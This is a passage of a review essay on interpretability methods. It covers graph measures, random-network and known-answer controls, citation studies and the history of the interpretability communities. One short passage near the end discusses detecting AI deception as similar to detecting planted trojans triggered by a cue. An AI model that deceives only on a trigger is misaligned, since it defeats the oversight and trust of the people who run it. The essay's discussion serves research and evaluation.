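*A Path Already Walked* (2026), a paper for a workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference, argues that interpretability researchers should borrow this discipline from network neuroscience. Before measuring a graph, they should declare which parts of the model are its nodes, how effects become connections, which prompts they used and what the shuffled graphs keep. The paper reports no experiments on transformers. It proposes eight predictions, each with a result that would count against it:

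| Property | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small-world structure: tight clusters joined by short paths | Stronger than in shuffled graphs, with hubs that help predict behaviour | Random-level structure, and hubs that add nothing |
| Rich club: hubs connected to one another | More links between hubs than chance, and hubs that are often important parts | No excess links, or only chance overlap |
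| Modules | Groups match functions such as copying or refusal | Match no better than chance |
| Communication routes | A mixture of routing rules predicts behaviour best | A single rule does as well |
| Motifs | z-scores sort fine-tuned models by behaviour | Sorting fails with properly shuffled graphs |
| Control points | Parts identified by control theory are good places to steer | No overlap with parts found by patching |
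| Cost and efficiency | Trained models make better trade-offs than alternatives | Effect depends on how one defines cost |
| Changing states | Patterns of connection recur and relate to behaviour | States fail to predict new behaviour |

The paper recommends keeping the order of the layers when shuffling the graphs. The three connections in a triangle can point in eight combinations of directions. Six of these form a feedforward loop and two form a cycle. During one pass through a transformer, information only moves forward, so every triangle is a feedforward loop. If shuffling made the directions random, a quarter of the triangles would become cycles, and feedforward loops would look like a motif in any transformer, even an untrained one.

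Researchers use shuffled graphs on language models mostly to study similarities between attention heads. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) connected heads whose activations varied together and compared the resulting graph with shuffled graphs that kept each head's number of connections. The small-world index was higher in models that did better on a reasoning benchmark, and it generally rose as one model trained.

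In this comparison, a high index is partly a product of the method. If head A has a correlation of 0.9 with head B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Huang and colleagues use a more complicated measure of similarity, but it probably also tends to create clusters, which shuffling destroys. This wouldn't by itself explain why the index differs between good and bad models, although many other things also change as a model trains.

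In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) treated attention heads in GPT-2 Small like brain regions in a scanner, measuring how strongly each head responded to 100,000 tokens of ordinary text and grouping heads whose responses rose and fell together. They compared the groups with a known circuit of 26 heads in seven roles, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups matched the roles with a score of 0.37 or 0.41, depending on the measure of correlation. Shuffling the roles among the 26 heads gave about 0.17, and a model with random weights scored 0.05.

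The methods include a shuffle that keeps each head's number of connections, but the main result relies on the other two controls. Heads with the same role in this circuit tend to be in the same or nearby layers, and heads in the same layer respond alike because they share an input. Groups that only followed the layers would therefore match the real roles better than shuffled ones, just as local wiring made the worm seem to have motifs. The random-weight model has the same layers, so its low score counts against this explanation, but its groups may not follow the layers as closely. A fairer test would shuffle roles only among heads in nearby layers.

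## Testing interpretation methods on systems with known answers

Researchers can test an interpretation method by applying it to a system they already understand and checking the answer, much as they use shuffled graphs to estimate how often a pattern turns up by chance. Neuroscientists have tried this with a dead fish and a computer chip, geoscientists with synthetic climate data, and AI researchers with untrained networks.

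### A dead fish in a scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during photographs and rest in each voxel, a small block of the scanned space. A voxel counted as active if noise alone would produce so large a difference less than once in 1,000 tests. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 met this threshold, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

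With 8,064 tests and a one in 1,000 chance of a false positive in each, we should expect about eight false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.999^8064, or 99.97%. The sixteen positives found are twice the expected number, but false positives come in clumps because neighbouring voxels share noise, and the team had smoothed the images, which spreads the noise further. Ignoring clusters of fewer than three voxels, as the team did, wasn't enough to remove them.

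Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. Keeping the risk of any false positive at 5% would require a p-value below 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006, for each voxel. Bennett and colleagues used two other corrections that miss fewer real effects. With either one, no voxels counted as active, even when they relaxed the error rate to 25%.

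### A microprocessor starting three games

Testing an analysis on a dead salmon can only show whether it finds something where there is nothing. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose a system with real structure to find. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, and applied neuroscience's usual methods to it while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Engineers know what every part of this chip does, and in the simulation Jonas and Kording could record or disable any of its 3,510 transistors.

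| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "cell types" | There is one physical type, used in different circuits |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors each stop only one game | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seem tuned to brightness | The examples have no direct role in setting it |
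| Look for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs, strong ones across groups | The interactions are simple, though the statistics resemble a brain's |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some true influences, some false or missing | The actual connections between the regions |
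| Reduce all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip computes |

In the disabling experiment, losing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and losing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. A game counted as working if it drew its first frame. If one of the remaining 186 transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, it was probably part of a general-purpose component, such as an adder, that only Donkey Kong needed before that frame, rather than a transistor specific to the game. Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation.

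The prediction test, Granger causality, correctly found that the chip's registers influence its accumulator, which holds intermediate results. For Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction. For Donkey Kong it suggested communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. The six components came from non-negative matrix factorisation, the method Lee and Seung had used on faces. Jonas and Kording chose six by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, so even the clearest components depended partly on their prior knowledge.

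Most of these measurements were accurate. The mistakes came from inferring function from them, and Jonas and Kording could recognise those mistakes only because they already knew how the chip worked. They had no numerical score for understanding, so they compared the results with what an engineering student learns. They also warned against generalising too readily from processors to brains. The same caution applies to neural networks, because removing any single transistor among 44% of those on the chip stopped all three games, whereas a language model often compensates for a missing part.

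### Climate data with known causes

Scoring a method requires knowing exactly how much each input contributed. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 points. The values were departures from the average, correlated across the globe as in real oceans. Each point had its own function *C*ᵢ, a line with several bends, and the quantity to predict was the sum

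*y* = *C*₁(*x*₁) + *C*₂(*x*₂) + … + *C*₄₅₈(*x*₄₅₈)

Point *i* therefore contributes exactly *C*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) compared with a map where every temperature is average. The team trained a network that explained over 99% of the variation in *y*, while linear regression explained 65%. They then correlated each method's map of contributions with the true map.

A year later, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) built a similar test for image networks in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. Each picture contained circular and square frames, and the network classified it by which shape covered more area. When the output was "circles", the pixels in circles counted for that output and the pixels in squares counted against it.

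Several of the methods they tested are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. Kindermans and colleagues developed PatternAttribution from Haufe's correction.

| Method | Correlation with truth, sea temperatures (average) | Correlation with truth, frames (example pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 | not comparable |
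| SmoothGrad | about 0 | not comparable |
| Setting each input to zero | 0.8 | not tested |
| Input multiplied by gradient | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Shapley values (approximate) | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | not tested | 0.4 |
| LRP, counting only positive inputs to each unit | scored separately | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, combining two rules | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |

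The gradient's score of zero follows from the design of the test. If the slope at some point is 2, a temperature one degree above average contributes 2 and one degree below contributes −2, but the gradient is 2 in both cases. Warm and cold departures are equally common, so the gradient has the right sign about half the time. As Mamalakis and colleagues point out, the gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution. The two scores on the alga network differed for the same reason.

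Integrated gradients did worse on the frames, partly because its maps were noisier. The combined version of LRP did best on them, but it can't assign any contribution to an input of zero. Mamalakis and colleagues showed this by subtracting 1 from every pixel, much as one might convert kelvin to Celsius, and adjusting the network's biases so that all its predictions stayed the same. The frames' pixels then had the value 0, and the method no longer assigned them any contribution.

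These benchmarks don't test interactions between inputs, which cause attribution the most trouble. The temperature data come from a sum of separate functions, so no point's effect depends on another's, unlike the effects of the alga's two nutrients. The known answer also describes the function that generated the data, and a network can reproduce that function almost perfectly while computing it differently. This difference matters little for input contributions but would matter a great deal for a claim about circuits.

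### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

AI researchers have more often used networks with random weights, which contain no learned mechanism for a method to find. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, all at once, layer after layer, or in a single layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a linear model the gradient equals the weights, so changing the weights must change a gradient-based explanation. A second test compared saliency maps from a network trained on correct labels with those from one trained on shuffled labels.

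The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that hardly depended on the network's weights or training data. Such maps can look convincing because they outline the object in the picture, but they can't show what a particular network has learned.

A method can fail this test because of the choice of pictures. If each photograph shows one large object, the method may outline that object for both a trained network and a random one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests because it highlighted the correct object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random ones.

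In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for probes that randomises the labels and leaves the network unchanged. For a probe that identifies parts of speech from a model's activations, the control task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, so "cat" might always count as a verb. The probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks at identifying parts of speech, and more selective.

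*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It scored 94.3% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random ones. The gap between these scores, called selectivity, was 19.8 points, the lowest of the probes compared, although another test had ranked this probe the most selective. The paper questions Hewitt and Liang's assumption that activations can't contain random labels. The objection seems right, because the random label depends only on the word, and the word can usually be identified from the model's activations.

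Researchers can also design a control to test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, with an average AUC advantage of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

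Thomas Heap and colleagues applied a version of the test to sparse autoencoders, using transformers with random weights. Their paper was first called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its present title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), implies that the problem lies in the scores rather than in the autoencoders.

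### Comparing an explanation with chance

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, Meloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat any explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. They should state its uncertainty and check whether the same method does as well on a suitable random network. If *k* out of *B* random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

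*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. If five of them match the trained network, *p* is 6/101, or about 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

One test compared probes on BERT, a trained language model, with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did much better than random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their results did not differ significantly from those on the random copies at any layer. Each probe had only 1,000 sentences, and the gap between the trained model and the copies widened in later layers, so training may have added something that the test was too weak to detect. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model than on the copies only in the middle layers.

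Meloux and colleagues point out that the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Unlike the fish, which received no usable information about the photographs, a random network receives the whole text. Its first step gives each word a vector, and even a random vector can identify the word "terrible". If a later layer multiplies its input by a random matrix *M*, the information usually survives, because *M* almost always has an inverse. A probe that used weights **w** before the layer can use (*M*⁻¹)ᵀ**w** after it and get the same result.

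To measure this effect, they trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160M as it processed place names, then randomised the model's layers but kept its trained word vectors. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes applied after the random layers still explained about 38%. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did significantly better than that, so the model does add geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. A positive result on a random network can therefore be correct, but it is an error to credit training with information that was already in the input.

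### Circuits that the data can't tell apart

A random network doesn't help when several explanations fit the trained network equally well. Meloux and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. To test whether a candidate circuit is responsible for the output, a researcher sets everything outside the circuit to zero and checks whether the output is still correct.

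| Proposed circuit | Output when *X* = 1 | Output when *X* = 0 | Output when *X* = 0 and the researcher sets A to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the usual test, which covers only the first two columns of outputs. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A alone and B alone, and no rule that treats the two units alike can break it. Setting A to 1 rules out B alone, and setting B to 1 rules out A alone, which leaves only the circuit with both units.

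Real networks are harder because nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. In an earlier study, also published in 2025, Meloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for explanations of toy networks. They found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, and they found explanations for random networks too. Many circuits remained even after they kept only those that were both accurate and minimal. In the same year, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that methods for matching a proposed algorithm to a network's activations can, in general, produce a match for random networks.

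Meloux and colleagues therefore separate errors that better statistics can fix from explanations that the evidence leaves undetermined. Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces chance findings, and comparing against a random network shows when a probe has merely recovered what was in the input. But more data and more random networks would not help researchers choose between A and B, because both reproduce the observed behaviour perfectly. For probes and sparse autoencoders, whose features can also differ between equally good solutions, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they allow. For circuits, they need more varied interventions. If several candidates remain, they should report all of them, as chemists report a range of possible spectra.

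Meloux and colleagues point out that even if a network runs one particular algorithm and so has one correct explanation, as some researchers reply, the evidence still has to distinguish that explanation from the others. The two-unit network does have a correct explanation, but the usual test can't identify it.

### Warnings that people already had

AI researchers used random controls long before 2025, but they applied them to one method at a time, and often only after the method had become popular. Adebayo's tests date from 2018, as does an early finding that probes succeed on randomised language models. Bricken's team tested a sparse autoencoder on shuffled weights in 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work for AI safety, still presents Hewitt and Liang's control tasks as a check on probes.

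It is less clear how much they knew of neuroscience's own tests. Jonas and Kording mentioned artificial neural networks as another system that scientists were trying to reverse engineer, and Kording co-wrote a 2019 paper on what it means to understand one. Meloux and colleagues cite the 2019 paper but not Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study, which is a closer precedent for their argument than the salmon study. They don't cite Hewitt and Liang either. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers studying image networks repeated neuroscience's move from selective single units to populations and causal tests, despite having its precedent. They show that the two histories are similar, but not whether the researchers had read the earlier work.

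Neuroscientists knew about the problem of multiple comparisons but didn't always correct for it, although every major fMRI software package included a correction. When Bennett and colleagues published the salmon study in a journal, they reported that 193 of 260 fMRI papers from 2008 in *NeuroImage* had made the correction, while only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had. They suspected that people were reluctant to risk losing their results. Computing time is also a poor reason to skip controls in AI, since several of those that Meloux and colleagues recommend take no more than one extra run of the model.

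## How much these fields cite one another

The evidence so far about who knew whose work comes from individual reference lists. Three studies have used citation databases to count citations across thousands of papers in closely related fields, but none measures how often AI safety interpretability and chemometrics, physics or neuroscience cite each other.

### Counting citations in bulk

Digital Science, a research data company, sorts publications into 172 fields. In *Fragmentation of AI research*, Draux mapped citations among these fields from 2014 to 2023. Six of the fields involve AI: artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the computational branches of mathematics, biology, chemistry and psychology. Artificial intelligence and machine learning were both close to computational mathematics. Computational biology and psychology cited machine learning, but less than 10% of computational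 chemistry's citations went to either artificial intelligence or machine learning.

Draux kept a link on the map only if it accounted for more than 10% of a field's citations. A field with 9% of its citations going to machine learning therefore looks the same as one with none, though 9% would be quite a lot for a branch of chemistry. The result also concerns what chemists take from AI, while the preceding sections mostly cover what AI researchers took from chemists. Chemometrics probably falls largely under analytical chemistry, which isn't one of the six fields.

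Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, came closer to measuring how much these fields cite one another. They studied explainable AI, the broad field that includes saliency maps and Shapley values. They started with 5,119 papers and added every paper that cites, or is cited by, more than one of them. This gave 20,604 papers, the oldest from 1889, with 306,668 citations among them.

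An algorithm then grouped papers into research areas according to how heavily they cite one another. It repeated the grouping for each year to follow the areas as they grew, split or broke up, and found 435 areas. To measure how much two areas cite each other, Cunningham and Greene divided the number of citations between them by the number of possible pairs with one paper from each area. Two areas of 50 papers each have 2,500 pairs, so 50 citations between them would give a score of 2%.

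Between 2000 and 2010, the areas that did most to connect the others were in computer science, statistics and psychology. Cunningham and Greene treat these areas as the foundations of explainable AI. Recent areas cite these foundations little, though the amount varies. Research on computer vision relies more on topics that have recently become central. Of three areas about fairness, the two on hate speech and gender bias cite the foundations less than the one on discrimination does.

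Research on neural networks split into two branches before 2005. One interprets trained networks by extracting rules from them, as Giles and colleagues did in 1992, and it kept growing steadily. The other, on recurrent and similar designs, broke up into applications and subfields.

The five most isolated areas deal with feature selection, predicting clicks, soil and water, diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images, and medical prediction models. Cunningham and Greene suspect that isolation does harm. They cite a review that found none of the COVID-19 classifiers fit for clinical use, and a study in atmospheric science in which correlated inputs produced explanations that contradicted what scientists knew about the underlying processes. But they don't check whether better-connected areas have fewer such failures. The isolation score may partly reflect an area's size. A paper can cite only so many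 others, so the share of possible pairs linked by a citation tends to fall as an area grows. Three of these five areas have more than 100 papers, while the median area has 50.

The main limitation for this question is how the papers were collected. A chemistry article enters the network only if it has citation links to explainable AI, so literature that explainable AI researchers have completely ignored can't appear, even as an isolated area.

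Another part of the study comes closer to detecting reinvention. Cunningham and Greene predicted how much any two areas should cite each other, based on how similar their texts are and which other areas they both cite, and looked for pairs that cited each other far less than predicted. Some of these gaps were between a method and a possible use. For example, research on counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different decision, exchanged few citations with research on medical images. Other gaps were between two areas that both study medical images. The same calculation might reveal a gap between interpretability and chemometrics if the two fields describe their problems in similar words.

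Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, asked whether other researchers in language processing use what interpretability researchers find. They took all the papers published at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023, and followed their citations to build a network of 185,384 publications. A classifier sorted the additional papers by topic from their titles and abstracts, with accuracies of about 78% and 88% on two test sets.

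Mosbach and colleagues found that a random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other topics, but 28 of the 50 most cited papers on other topics didn't draw heavily on any interpretability research. They also surveyed 138 people in the field. Among those who don't work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas. Some respondents thought interpretability needed more connections with other disciplines.

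These figures show that other researchers in language processing read interpretability work, but not that interpretability researchers read chemistry or neuroscience. Mosbach and colleagues also left out forum posts and Anthropic's online articles, so their network covers the older community of language researchers much better than it covers AI safety.

### Eight older works and two reviews

A small but more direct check is to search the reference lists of two long reviews of mechanistic interpretability by hand for eight works from the older fields: Garson's and Olden's importance scores, Lawton and Sylvestre's curve resolution, Keinan's combined lesions, Haufe's correction, Sussillo and Barak's search for fixed points, Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study, and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's 2008 method for comparing representations.

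The reference list in Bereska and Gavves contains none of the eight works. The one in Sharkey and colleagues lacks at least six: Garson; Lawton and Sylvestre; Keinan; Haufe; Jonas and Kording; and Kriegeskorte. Two reviews are a very small sample, and the eight works aren't a random selection, because they were chosen in hindsight as relevant.

Bereska and Gavves do cite more recent work on several of the same subjects, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on importance, and Ghorbani and Zou on Shapley values for neurons. They also cite a 2019 paper by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, who proved that data can't determine a disentangled representation without further assumptions, a problem related to the chemists' rotational ambiguity. Nothing on their reference list is close to Sussillo and Barak's method. The only article from a neuroscience journal is Olshausen and Field's 1997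 paper on sparse coding. The list has more than thirty posts from LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, the two websites where AI safety researchers publish most of their informal work.

Sharkey and colleagues go further into neuroscience. They credit the "neuron doctrine" to Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Charles Sherrington, and cite the monkey study by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues alongside Rigotti's on polysemantic neurons.

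Some of these omissions are easy to defend. A review of methods for language models does not need Garson's formula, which ecologists had shown to be worse than its rivals. The omission of Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study is harder to explain, because both reviews call for testing interpretability methods on systems whose workings are already known. Bereska and Gavves recommend Tracr, a program that turns human-written code into a transformer, so that researchers know what a method should find. Jonas and Kording had argued for such tests six years before Tracr. Still, the review authors may have known the study without citing it.

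### Two communities and one kind of model

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups that both studied language models but failed to read each other's work. One group, researchers in language processing, was analysing the insides of neural networks by 2016, starting with recurrent networks. They founded a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and ACL gave the subject its own track in 2020. By then they had trained probes, traced grammar in attention patterns, looked for neurons that respond to sentiment or syntax, and argued about whether any of this showed what caused a model's behaviour.

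Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, where it was a new direction. When its founders turned to language models in 2021, a field with similar aims and methods already existed, but they did not join it. One reason may be that machine learning researchers paid little attention to language at the time. In 2020, more than three times as many ICML papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the ACL conferences. Newcomers then learned the subject from tutorials and guides that often covered research on language models only from 2021 or 2022 onward.

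Many language researchers, in turn, didn't know that a second community was growing on forums and chat servers. Its members may have taken the researchers' absence there for a lack of interest. The language researchers' complaints became public when the newcomers started to publish at conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one prominent paper failed to engage with about five years of relevant work. Another language researcher, Jacob Andreas, joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

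Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community, and the newcomers might have written the history differently. But they credit the newcomers with the field's popularity and much of its energy, and report attempts at reconciliation on both sides. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers onto a panel in 2023, where Nanda conceded that they seldom published at the specialised language venues. One deterrent was ACL's policy on preprints, which ACL has since changed. Many language researchers now call their own work mechanistic, partly because students and funders like the word.

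Two groups studying the same models missed each other's papers, so it isn't surprising that neither had read a 1971 paper describing a method for separating spectra.

Stephen Casper gave an insider's explanation in February 2023, writing that most interpretability research for AI safety came from a few places whose members knew one another and shared a forum. Casper had often heard people there advise junior researchers to start a project rather than spend much time on the literature, and had heard "traditional interpretability" used as a mild insult. Of the 21 subsections in a 2022 survey of methods that Casper helped to write, only one was about circuits, and the safety community had produced a significant part of the work in only four.

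The advice is based on one person's experience, though two readers reported the same problem in the post's comments. One had seen it in research on how AI systems could learn human values. The other had seen it in research on causality, where people in the community relied on an old textbook and had missed much of the later work.

The advice is reasonable for a new subject, where a student can reach an open problem within weeks and may learn more from an experiment than from fifty papers. It works less well when the answer has already been published under another name.

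### Searching with the wrong words

Even a researcher who wants to read widely has to know what to search for.

| In AI interpretability | In an older field |
|---|---|
| Probe | Decoder (neuroscience) |
| Ablation | Lesion (neuroscience) |
| Difference of means | Pattern, up to scale (brain imaging) |
| Attribution | Sensitivity analysis or variable importance (chemistry, ecology) |
| Features that differ between training runs | Rotational ambiguity (chemistry) |

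A search for the terms on the left will find little of the literature on the right. Terms that the fields share can cause worse problems. Decoder weights are filters in neuroscience but patterns in a sparse autoencoder, so advice about interpreting them would be backwards if applied to the other kind of decoder.

Differences in wording would also at least partly defeat the method Cunningham and Greene used to find gaps, because it predicts citations between two areas from how similar their texts are.

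Where work is published also affects who cites it. Garson's article appeared in a magazine for programmers, and most of the chemists' work appeared in journals that computer scientists would otherwise have no reason to read. Research posted on a forum is just as hard for chemists to find.

The networks also differ in size. In their tutorial for chemists, Smits and colleagues thought a network with about 4,000 weights might be too large, while a language model has billions. A reader who found the tutorial today could reasonably assume it had nothing to offer.

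Network size is an obstacle for some methods, such as calculating the full range of possible spectra or testing every combination of lesions. But it doesn't change why a decoder gives a large weight to a channel that contains no signal. Haufe's example has two channels, and the same argument applies to 4,096 channels.

### In defence of starting again

One of several replies from Casper's critics rejected the premise, arguing that reframing and reinventing ideas has value. Merton would have agreed, and the history of superposition gives the objection some support. Sanjeev Arora's account of superposition in word vectors was published in 2016, but few people looked for anything similar inside transformers until Elhage and colleagues restated the idea using small networks that anyone could train.

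Other readers accepted that reinvention is wasteful but disputed Casper's examples. Casper had argued that explaining a network's mechanism amounts to program synthesis, which means automatically writing code to meet a specification, and that researchers should use that field's tools. One reader replied that this was possible but far from obvious, and that the connection was too weak to count as reinvention. The connection still proved useful. A year later, Michaud and colleagues put both "program synthesis" and "mechanistic interpretability" in the subtitle of their paper on turning networks into code.

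Casper had also described detecting deception as almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and triggers with a particular cue. A reader replied that deception is much less clearly defined, because it depends on how the model reasons and may not produce behaviour that looks very different. Casper's point still holds for a model that deceives only when it recognises a certain cue.

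In another exchange, the critic suggested that academic research on causality already covered finite factored sets, a theory of cause and time from the safety community. After a reader followed the link and couldn't find the overlap, the critic conceded that the two were different theories that tried to answer the same question. Reading the academic work might still have helped the theory's authors, but they had not reinvented it.

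As these exchanges show, people can easily mistake a shared question for a shared answer.

### Comparing networks without matching their units

In one well-known case, the later authors did give credit. In 2008, Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis to compare brains with one another and with computer models. Neurons in a monkey can't be matched one to one with voxels in a human brain scan or units in a model, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared relations between stimuli instead. The researcher shows each system the same pictures and measures, for every pair of pictures, how different the two patterns of activity are. This gives one table per system, and the researcher can correlate the tables because they all have the same rows and columns.

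The alga network has four possible inputs. The straight-line distances between their activation vectors in the hidden layer are:

| | Clean water | Nutrient 1 | Nutrient 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.35 |
| Nutrient 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Nutrient 2 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Both | 1.35 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |

The zeros between the two nutrients show that the hidden layer doesn't distinguish them. Reversing the signs at unit A, so that its activation becomes 1 − *A*, leaves the table unchanged, so the method is unaffected by this kind of ambiguity in a network's weights.

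Simon Kornblith, Mohammad Norouzi, Honglak Lee and Geoffrey Hinton proposed centred kernel alignment in 2019 for comparing layers of artificial networks. For each layer, they subtract the average activation vector and then take the dot product of the vectors for every pair of inputs *i* and *j*. If *K*ᵢⱼ is the result for one layer and *L*ᵢⱼ for the other, the simplest version of the score is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ² )

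The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and it is exactly 1 for the two versions of the alga network's hidden layer. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Using the score, they matched layers to their counterparts in another network about 99% of the time, while older methods based on canonical correlation mostly failed.

Centred kernel alignment and Kriegeskorte's representational similarity analysis are related but can give different results. Comparing the alga network's inputs with its hidden layer gives a centred kernel alignment of 0.66, but the rank correlation between the two tables of distances, the usual last step in representational similarity analysis, is 0. About 70% of the sum in the alignment's numerator comes from entries where *i* = *j*, which compare each input with itself and which representational similarity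 analysis leaves out. These entries usually matter much less with thousands of inputs instead of four.

Kornblith and colleagues took the score from earlier research on kernels, a family of similarity measures in machine learning, and they credit Kriegeskorte for the use of similarity tables in neuroscience. Kornblith had trained as a neuroscientist, so, as with Haufe's correction and the search for fixed points, someone who had worked in both fields brought the idea from one to the other. Bereska and Gavves later cited Kornblith but not Kriegeskorte.

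Both methods measure how similar two representations are, but not what either one represents. In 2023 MohammadReza Davari and colleagues also showed that moving a few data points can greatly change the alignment score while changing the network's behavior little.

### Importing neuroscience on purpose

Several groups have recently proposed deliberately bringing neuroscience's frameworks into interpretability. In 2024, Zhonghao He and colleagues argued for using the three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for any system that processes information. At the computational level, the alga network computes whether exactly one nutrient is present. At the algorithmic level, it detects whether any nutrient is present and subtracts a signal that detects both. At the level of implementation, it uses four weights of 6 and biases of −3 and −9. An explanation can be correct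 at one level and leave the others largely unexplained, since many sets of weights carry out the same algorithm. Zhonghao He's group wants researchers to say which level they are studying and to choose their tools accordingly.

Martina Vilas and colleagues made a related argument at ICML the same year. They pointed out that critics of interpretability were raising objections that cognitive neuroscientists had already faced, and proposed building on how those scientists connect mechanisms with behaviour. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues focused on what an experiment allows a researcher to conclude, using cases such as the finches that recovered their song after a lesion.

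According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language researchers such as Belinkov were already using "mechanisms" by 2018 to mean a network's internal algorithm, a sense suggested by Marr. Interpretability researchers who learn about Marr's levels from neuroscience may therefore be adopting an idea that language researchers had already taken up.

There is also reason to be cautious about borrowing from neuroscience, because its standard analyses failed to explain a microprocessor, and a language model is harder to understand than a chip that its engineers fully documented. Neuroscientists' experience of drawing wrong conclusions may be more useful to interpretability researchers than their techniques.

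All three proposals are mainly arguments, and none shows that an imported framework would have changed the result of a particular study. Fel and colleagues came closer in the same month as Hu, when they tested Haufe's distinction on an image classifier.
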